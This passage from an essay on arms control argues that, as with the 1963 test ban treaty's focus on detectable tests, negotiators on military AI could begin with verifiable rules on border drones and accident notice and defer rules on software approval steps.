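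Better measurement alone would not be enough. New START had some of the best inspection rules ever written, yet inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Scientists cannot create the political will for an agreement, but they can widen the range of agreements that governments could accept. In 1958, Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests from a distance. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell them from earthquakes. Negotiators on military AI could similarly start with rules on drones near borders and prompt notice of accidents, and postpone rules on the approval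 step inside the software until researchers find a way to check it.
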